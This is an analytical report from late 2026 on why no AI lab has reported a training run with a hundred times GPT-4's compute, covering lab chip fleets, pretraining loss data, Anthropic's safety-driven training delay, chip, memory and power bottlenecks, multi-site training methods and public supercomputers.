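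Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He said that tying up about half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", and he did not expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027. GPT-6 Astra came close in September 2026, at an estimated 9.4e26 FLOP including training after pretraining.

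User demand has kept growing. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To get more chips, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from their owner, SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. The hundredfold run would take 205 days on Colossus 1, and in that time the whole deal brings SpaceX up to $8.4 billion. SpaceX had its own frontier lab but chose to rent the chips out, which is good evidence that a run of this size has to compete with very profitable alternatives.

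Experiments take a large share of the chips left for research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and finds the same pattern at other labs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it spends heavily on one long run.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 if it grew at a steady rate through the year, and half of that went to research. The hundredfold run in 16-bit arithmetic would have taken about 37% of the year's research compute. If experiments again took more than half of that compute, the run would have used most of what was left for training all the company's models.

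GPT-6 Astra was pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, which gives an idea of how many chips a lab will commit to one model. If those GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and ran at 40% utilisation, the estimated 9.4e26 FLOP would have taken about 109 days. The cluster would then have made up about 15% of OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, and a smaller share of its fleet by summer 2026. The same cluster would have needed eight months for the hundredfold run. OpenAI could probably have found a second cluster of that size, so by 2026 it was limited more by its priorities than by a lack of machines.

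### Cheaper ways to a better model

For about two years, reinforcement learning was the better bargain. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI couldn't have done that by the summer of 2025, and its competitors were not going to wait. It released a model with less pretraining than GPT-4.5 and relied on reinforcement learning to make it reason well. (GPT-4.5, the large model of February 2025, had disappointed many people. You believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.)

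Test results support this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress starting around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and let models write out long chains of reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not been training models for that set-up.

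Better pretraining still seems to matter, though. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models whose developers publish the parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range from 35 to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a developer that stopped improving its pretraining would progress at about half speed.

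Reinforcement learning is also a poor explanation for why no company has reported a run of this size. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts all the compute used to train a model, not only pretraining. A lab that concentrated on reinforcement learning when it took little compute reported a small total, but the total rises as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch's researchers thought in 2025 that the compute used for reinforcement learning could keep growing at its current rate for little more than a year, and that it was already becoming comparable with the compute used for pretraining. A lab could reach 2.1e27 FLOP in future by adding a very long course of reinforcement learning to a pretraining run no larger than Astra's.

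A very large model is also expensive to use. At the Chinchilla ratio, the hundredfold run would produce a model with ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4, so each answer would take about ten times as much computation. A company that now uses half its fleet to serve users would need five times its entire fleet to give the same number of answers with the larger model.

The developer can reduce the cost of serving by training a smaller model on more text. With 2 trillion active parameters, the hundredfold run would use 175 trillion tokens. With 1 trillion, it would use 350 trillion, more than the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate as the effective stock of public text. The supply of text therefore limits how small the model can be, unless the developer generates a lot of training text by machine. The cost of serving is a reason not to sell a huge model widely, but a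 company could still train one and keep it in house, using it only to train smaller models.

Better algorithms give developers a reason to wait. If methods improve threefold a year, a result that takes 2.1e27 FLOP now will take 7e26 in a year. Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, which shows how far a company can get with better methods. More compute doesn't make up for weaker methods. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

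A weakness of this argument is that better methods improve large runs as well as small ones, so a company with good algorithms and plenty of chips still gets a better model from the larger run. Better methods do make the larger run less urgent, because a lab that can beat its rivals with a run of 1e26 FLOP has little reason to spend twenty times as much. Once the leading labs all have similar methods, the size of the run may again determine which of them has the best model.

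### What OpenAI's loss data add

OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The losses show when the company was improving its pretraining and when it was not.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss from the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.91 thus corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%.

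OpenAI tested its models on part of its own program code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

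Most of that improvement is very recent. Cotra and Denain worked with Tom Cunningham at METR, which measures what AI models can do, to fit two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The lines meet in February 2026, when losses began to fall seven times as fast. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The fleet figures are consistent with this. OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while its pretraining barely improved, so most of the new chips must have been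 used for something other than pretraining.

The change in 2026 has at least two possible explanations. One is that research itself has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a more ordinary one. It treats as common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI completed a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. In this account, OpenAI had solved the problems and could apply all the accumulated improvements and a much larger fleet of machines in a few quick steps.

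If gw is right, the run is missing partly because OpenAI did not know how to do it well, even with the chips. This accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall, so it is at least as good an explanation as a sudden acceleration in research. If it is correct, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The losses of the next few models should show which explanation is better.

The measurements may be flawed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort a comparison of loss per token, and it admits the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend in the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, but OpenAI did not publish that, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from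 better methods.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a matching rise in test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its old trend while two general indexes of ability did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A company deciding whether to pay for a much larger pretraining run therefore has one more reason to doubt what the money would buy.

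### Would anyone have said so?

Companies have reasons to keep a large run quiet. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its losses because competitors could use them to see where it stands. Competitors would learn even more from training compute, since they could combine it with the loss to work out how efficient OpenAI's methods are. OpenAI's chart also includes an unnamed internal model, with no compute figure, that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest released model.

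Outsiders would struggle to detect the run from estimates of a company's chips alone. Epoch bases its estimates on power, spending and chip sales, which look the same whether a chip is training a model or answering questions. If OpenAI has 7 million H100-equivalents, the run would use 9% of them for 100 days, which is well within the error of the estimate. Rumours are also inconclusive. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, while other estimates were about a tenth of that.

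A lab could hide such a run in 2026, but secrecy doesn't explain why none was reported in earlier years. In 2024, no lab had enough machines to do the run without anyone noticing that its products had stalled.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has given a different reason for waiting. It decided to require a higher safety standard before training its next generation of models, and on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve alignment, which means making the model reliably act as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait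 longer if necessary.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

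None of this explains why there was no hundredfold run before November 2026, but it may affect when the first one happens. Vladimir Nesov's latest guess is that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, some 70 times as much as GPT-4. If that is the model Anthropic has delayed, security and alignment, rather than a lack of chips, are holding up a run not far short of a hundredfold.

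Formal limits could follow. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on levels of loss that none of them will go below until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks. One, Lorica reports, is that it would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but warn that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

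A limit on loss would also affect companies differently from a limit on FLOP. Developers with better algorithms need less compute to reach a given loss, so the most efficient labs would hit the limit with the smallest runs. A company with good methods would have to stop well short of the 2.1e27 FLOP that a company with poor methods might be free to use for pretraining.

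## What stands between a buyer with money and the chips and power?

Making an accelerator takes about four months once the factories have spare capacity. In December 2026 they have very little spare capacity, because Nvidia, Google and other large customers have already booked much of the output for 2027. Getting electricity can take longer than getting chips, since a large new connection to an American power grid takes more than four and a half years, although there are ways to avoid the queue.

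### From a design to a working cluster

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the world's accelerators, but they rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into bare chips, called dies, roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

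The scarce process in 2026 is N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that all the main accelerator families are moving to N3 at the same time. The processors and network switches in an AI rack need N3 wafers too. Phones and laptops used to take most of the N3 supply, but AI takes just under 60% in 2026 and, in the report's model, 86% in 2027. Chiam, Xie and Wang expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years, because it must build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines.

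Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced dies, so wafers were not yet the problem.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia wants the newest version, HBM4, to run at about 11 gigabits a second per pin. In March all three struggled to make enough chips that fast, and Micron was behind the other two.

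In advanced packaging, about eight weeks before shipment, TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount the dies and memory together on a base with very fine wiring. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, estimates that it could reach 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026. Other firms could add 50,000 to 60,000. Chiam and colleagues therefore described packaging as tight but easing. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026), however, found the shortage spreading to production equipment and packaging materials. TrendForce expects the worst of the shortage to begin easing by 2027.

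Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the accelerators into racks. An Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, joined by links so fast that the GPUs work almost as one chip. The hundredfold run would fill 486 racks of Rubin GPUs if it used 8-bit arithmetic, or 2,111 if it used 16-bit. Switches and optical fibre, mostly from Nvidia, Broadcom and their suppliers, join the racks into a cluster. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) assumes three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Getting from wafer to working cluster therefore takes about seven months, if there is no queue at any step and a building is ready.

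The run would use only a small part of the world's output of N3 wafers and HBM, so the buyer's difficulty is persuading suppliers to sell it that share. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers that go into phones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could make 700,000 Rubins. At that rate, the 152,000 Rubins for the 16-bit run need about 24,000 wafers, or roughly 2% of the year's N3 output. At 288 gigabytes each, they would take about 1% of the year's HBM. The 8-bit run needs less than a quarter as many wafers and less than a quarter as much HBM.

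### The memory shortage

HBM and ordinary working memory (DRAM) are made in the same factories. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4 uses nearly four times as much. A memory maker that adds a gigabyte of HBM therefore gives up roughly three or four gigabytes of memory for phones, PCs and servers.

In *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*, a July release from the market researcher IDC, Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) reported that memory costs had risen nearly 300% in a year. Gangwar (2026) gives IDC's December forecast in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files.

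| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | −14% | −12.6% |
| Average smartphone price | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| PC shipments | −13.9% | −11.2% |

Phone makers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027.

Falling phone and PC sales free some memory for AI, but not enough. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% cut in consumer shipments would release about 3% of the world's DRAM. In March they assumed that shipments would fall by 10 to 15%, which is close to IDC's current figures, and judged that the drop would not change the overall balance of supply and demand.

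Forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will end. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reports that Micron has already committed most of next year's supply and expects the squeeze to tighten through 2028. *Sigmaintell: Memory shortage to ease in 2027* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Beijing consultancy expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as factories expand. The later date looks more likely. Micron benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but its committed supply is backed by signed orders. IDC's forecast is also newer than Sigmaintell's, and IDC has cut 72 million phones from its 2027 figure since August.

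IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, so a buyer of accelerators is better placed than a phone maker to get memory. But that buyer will probably pay more. Ordinary DRAM is now so expensive that memory makers can earn at least as much from it as from HBM sold under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that customers who want extra HBM will have to offer higher prices when they next negotiate, for 2027.

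### How suppliers choose their customers

Chip suppliers sell scarce capacity well in advance, mostly to customers who commit to large purchases over several years, rather than auctioning it to the highest bidder each month. The customer gets a place in the queue, and the supplier can build factories knowing that somebody will pay for the output.

Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" because it decides how to divide N3 capacity among its customers. It favours AI chips because they are large and need complicated packaging, so it earns more from each one, and because the AI labs' long commitments give it confidence that demand will last. Nvidia has also used its size to reserve packaging capacity. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* reports that Nvidia has taken more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027. Until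 TSMC has more cleanroom space, a customer can get extra N3 wafers only if another gives them up.

A buyer of finished accelerators meets the same kind of rationing from Nvidia. A cloud company that orders every year, and has a building with power ready, is a safer customer than a newcomer that wants one huge delivery. A newcomer can improve its position by paying in advance, signing for several years and securing a site first. The 27,500 Rubins planned for Japan's national cluster suggest that a public buyer can get an allocation near the size of the 8-bit run. (Export controls restrict what Chinese buyers can get, and a government with a legal claim to priority could jump the queue. Later sections take up both.)

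### What a latecomer can do

**Renting from a cloud provider** avoids having to order chips and build a data center, but most large clusters are already rented out on long contracts. A latecomer can sign for capacity that is still under construction or pay another company to give up its own, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX.

**The buyer could use Google's or Amazon's chips.** Google supplies its TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, and Amazon rents out its Trainium chips. These chips need the same N3 wafers, HBM and packaging as Nvidia's, so they don't end the shortage. But Google and Amazon have their own bookings with TSMC, so the buyer has other sellers to approach. The buyer's engineers would probably have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

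**Designing a chip** typically takes two years or more the first time, and the buyer then still has to find a manufacturer, memory and packaging. Even Meta, with its huge budget, makes its own MTIA accelerators in much lower volumes than the other big families. The buyer could avoid TSMC by using Samsung, which has won some of Tesla's chip programmes, or Intel, which has the American government's backing, but neither would increase the supply of HBM. This is clearly the worst option for a single training run, though it could make sense for a state or company that plans to train models for a decade.

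### Finding the power

The hundredfold run would draw about 0.86 gigawatts for 100 days on H100s, which is roughly the scale of the largest sites now in use. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's "gigawatt-scale" cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several linked buildings. Meta has finished the first phase, used it to train its Muse models, and plans to reach about a million GPUs. Even 200,000 Nvidia GB200s, one of the two GPU types installed there, could do the run in about four months at 40% utilisation.

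Cottier finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. He expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the next group of very large sites should begin to open.

A buyer starting now would probably order newer chips and need far less power. On Rubin chips, the run would draw about 87 megawatts in 8-bit arithmetic, which an ordinary large data centre could supply, or about 380 megawatts in 16-bit, which would require one of the bigger AI sites.

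**Grid queues.** Before connecting a large new customer, a grid operator has to check whether its lines and power stations can carry the load, and often has to build more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from late 2025, reports that American requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months. A buyer who joined that queue today would get power in the middle of 2031. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies to build data centres for them.

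Utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks, so the grid has more spare power than the queue suggests. One gas plant in Maryland has about 800 megawatts to spare and produces only 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who calculated that the existing American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts of data centres if those data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Such cuts would be easy to accommodate in a training run but more awkward for a company that answers users' questions round the clock.

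**On-site gas.** A developer can burn gas in its own turbines beside the data centre. xAI and Meta both started large sites with hundreds of megawatts from off-grid sources, enough for either Rubin version of the run. Developers usually do this only until the grid connection arrives. xAI's Colossus later took electricity from the grid at off-peak times and used its own generators when demand was high. Epoch AI knew of no AI site planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and a site that size would need something like a large gas pipeline. Smaller projects still need turbines, fuel and permits.

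**Construction.** The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is typical of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives it about two years, a few thousand construction workers and a cost of $32 billion, including the computers. The buildings for the Rubin run would be much cheaper. At Epoch AI's price of $12 million a megawatt, they would cost around $1 billion for the 8-bit run and $4.6 billion for the 16-bit run, without the chips. xAI built its first Memphis cluster much faster than two years, but by taking over an existing factory. (A later section looks at how.)

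### Splitting the run between sites

A buyer who can't find 380 megawatts in one place might find 95 megawatts at each of four sites. Whether that helps depends on how much data the sites have to send each other.

The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and uses its own share of every batch of text to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how each parameter should change. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same update, so their copies stay identical. If one site is late, all the others have to wait for it. This method normally requires very fast connections, identical chips, and a stable set of machines that rarely fail, according to *Agora* (2026).

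Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a 5e28 FLOP run, with about 24 times the compute of the hundredfold run, spread across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each batch takes about five seconds, so the sites must finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. Distance is a minor obstacle, since a signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger one, because each link has to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres.

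The same reasoning gives less demanding requirements for the hundredfold run, using the model with 4.2 trillion parameters and 84 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, which gives a batch of about 225 million tokens here. The run then has about 373,000 updates, one every 23 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange carries 67 terabits. Sending that in 5% of the 23 seconds requires a link of about 58 terabits a second, less than a third of MAREA's capacity. A mixture-of-experts model with one parameter in thirty active would need about 16 times as much link capacity, because the gradient covers the inactive parameters too.

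A large company can build links like these. Smaller organizations may have to make do with ordinary connections, and for them the alternative is to exchange less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps and then reports only how far its parameters have moved. With M sites, the average movement is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

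where θ_old is the shared set of parameters after the last exchange and θ_m is the set that site m has reached since. A second algorithm uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from there.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. For the hundredfold run, that would mean one exchange every 3.2 hours instead of every 23 seconds. A link of 116 gigabits a second could complete each exchange in about ten minutes. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't have to stop. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the waiting further by letting the sites' copies of the model agree only approximately.

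The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of their work. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, split across eight sites, would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.4e27 FLOP at a single site. By the same rule, splitting the run across two sites would lose about 13% of the compute.

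A newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), may do better. It lets each group of chips train without waiting for the others, while a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, with eight groups and no failures, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training, and training it took about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Results were similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters. But test scores for small models are noisy, so a moderate loss of efficiency could easily go unnoticed. The model in the example above is also nearly 500 times larger than the largest one tested.

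Their method also limits the damage when hardware fails, since a fault stops only one group. In simulations of 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop faulty machines. Each simulated chip caused an interruption about once a year. Meta recorded one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years for each GPU, so a well-run cluster would gain less.

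### How far anyone has taken it

Companies already split frontier runs over short distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Meta's Prometheus works the same way. Nvidia ran the largest published long-distance test by model size, splitting a 340-billion-parameter model's training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that Nvidia averaged the gradients in stages and sent them in chunks to limit the data crossing the long link.

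The 2026 results use much slower connections and smaller models. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the ordinary internet by participants who did not have to know or trust each other. They exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them more than 146-fold.

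At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished internet projects of this kind had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, which is 3,500 to 35,000 times less than the hundredfold run needs. The largest such network at the time, the one behind Covenant-72B, would take 74 years to complete that run. Epoch AI thinks the bandwidth problem is solvable and that these networks mainly lack chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Most of the machines only generate attempts at tasks, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. A buyer with one good site and several poor ones could pretrain at the good site and use the others for reinforcement learning.

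Suppliers have begun to sell the equipment needed to link data centres. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a commercial cluster that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them, because splitting a training run across sites adds engineering work and points of failure.

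### What binds first

For a buyer who wants to finish the run in 2027, chips are the first constraint. There isn't time to build a large site, so the buyer needs an existing one, where the accelerators already have users. New accelerators depend on N3 wafers and memory that TSMC, Micron and other suppliers have largely promised to other customers. Offering more money helps only if a tenant agrees to give up its accelerators or another customer agrees to give up its wafers or memory.

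For a buyer who builds a site, power becomes the main obstacle. Construction would last until about the end of 2028. By then the packaging shortage should have eased, TSMC should have more N3 capacity, and IDC expects memory supply to be recovering. The buyer can wait for chips during construction, so the chip shortage might add little delay. How serious the power problem is depends on the site. If the buyer insists on a new grid connection of over 200 megawatts, the run can't start before 2031. With on-site gas, several smaller sites or an agreement to cut consumption at peak times, it might start two years earlier.

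Epoch AI predicted in 2024 that power would be the first limit on the growth of training runs up to 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. That forecast concerned runs of around 2e29 FLOP, about a hundred times larger than the 2.1e27 FLOP run considered here. A buyer using the newest chips for this smaller run needs so little power that the chips are harder to get, at least until 2028.

In two years, a buyer who starts building today could carry out a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. By then, if the largest sites keep growing at the rate Cottier measured, they will have about eleven times as much computing power as now, and the leading companies could do such a run in days.

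## Could existing public supercomputers do it?

No public supercomputer known to be running in December 2026 is big enough for the hundredfold run, so a government could not use one to avoid the queues for chips and power. Even with no other users, El Capitan in California would need almost four years for the run, and JUPITER in Germany about seven. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, plans a machine called Solstice that could do it in five months or less.

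### A shrinking share

In 2019 the largest AI computers belonged to governments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly that changed. The researchers searched the web for AI supercomputers in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and again country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers checked each candidate by hand. They also used company announcements, the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's database of models. They included about 500 machines, each with chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

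Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in this data set in 2019 and about 15% in early 2025. The share owned by companies rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public machines. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. Much of the difference comes from spending, since El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus about $7 billion.

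The data set covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Companies announce their machines less often than governments do, so the true public share was probably below 15%.

It has probably fallen further since. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones. If both trends continued after March 2025, the public share would be about 8% by now. OpenAI's fleet alone grew four and a half times during 2025, while few large public machines opened. In the November 2026 ranking from TOP500 (2026), the top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever. (Companies often leave their AI clusters out of this ranking, so it is a better guide to public machines than to private ones.)

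### Machines built for simulation

The TOP500 list ranks computers by how fast they solve linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Scientists who simulate the climate or a nuclear explosion need that precision, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a language model requires much less precision, so developers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 does about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones.

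A machine's rank is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would train a model. The current number one, LineShine in Shenzhen, has ordinary processors and no accelerators. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, TOP500's June 2026 announcement, gives results for a mixed-precision test, in which the computer does most of the work with shorter numbers and then corrects the answer. LineShine came fourth on this test, at 3.6 times its 64-bit speed, and El Capitan came first, at 9.2 times its own 64-bit speed.

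In a starker example from Pilz and colleagues, Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar 64-bit scores, but Eagle, which uses H100s, is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and El Capitan use AMD chips, and Argonne's Aurora uses Intel chips, so a team would also have to adapt training software written for Nvidia chips. JUPITER and Switzerland's Alps are closer to a company's AI cluster because they use Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU to an H100-type GPU.

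### How long the run would take

JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200s. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples, its total speed is

24,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second

Dividing 2.1e27 by that gives 221 million seconds, or seven years. The same calculation for other machines gives these times, assuming that nobody else uses them:

| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit | 8-bit |
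|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 GH200 | 15.6 years | 7.8 years |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 11.6 years | no suitable format |
| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 GH200 | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |
| El Capitan, Livermore | about 44,500 AMD MI300A | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |

The mixed-precision test allows a rough check. El Capitan performed 16.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on it, and at that speed the run would take 4.0 years. At their own scores, Aurora would take 5.7 years and LineShine 8.4 years.

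Even the shortest of these times is well over 11 months, which is about the longest that training stays useful for an owner who can't replace the machine. In 11 months, all of JUPITER could do 2.7e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Even combined, Frontier, JUPITER and El Capitan would need two years, and El Capitan is mainly used for classified work on nuclear weapons.

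Public machines look much better for smaller runs. JUPITER could complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in four months and El Capitan in a little over two. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. A government with a whole exascale machine, a team as efficient as Anthropic's and enough additional computing power for experiments could therefore train a strong model on hardware it already owns. (Whether it could find such a team is a matter for later sections.)

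### How public machines share out their time

Research groups do not normally get a whole public machine for months. In the United States, the largest programme for allocating supercomputer time is INCITE, which the Department of Energy runs for Frontier and Aurora. Researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies can apply. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 call for proposals* (2026) appeared in April 2026 for time starting in January 2027. Outside experts review the science, and staff at the computing centres check that the applicants' software can use the machine well.

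INCITE measures awards in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of a node, one of the servers that make up a supercomputer. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, up to 60% of each machine's time is set aside for the programme. Awards should normally be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, and applicants who want more must justify it explicitly. Projects can last one to three years.

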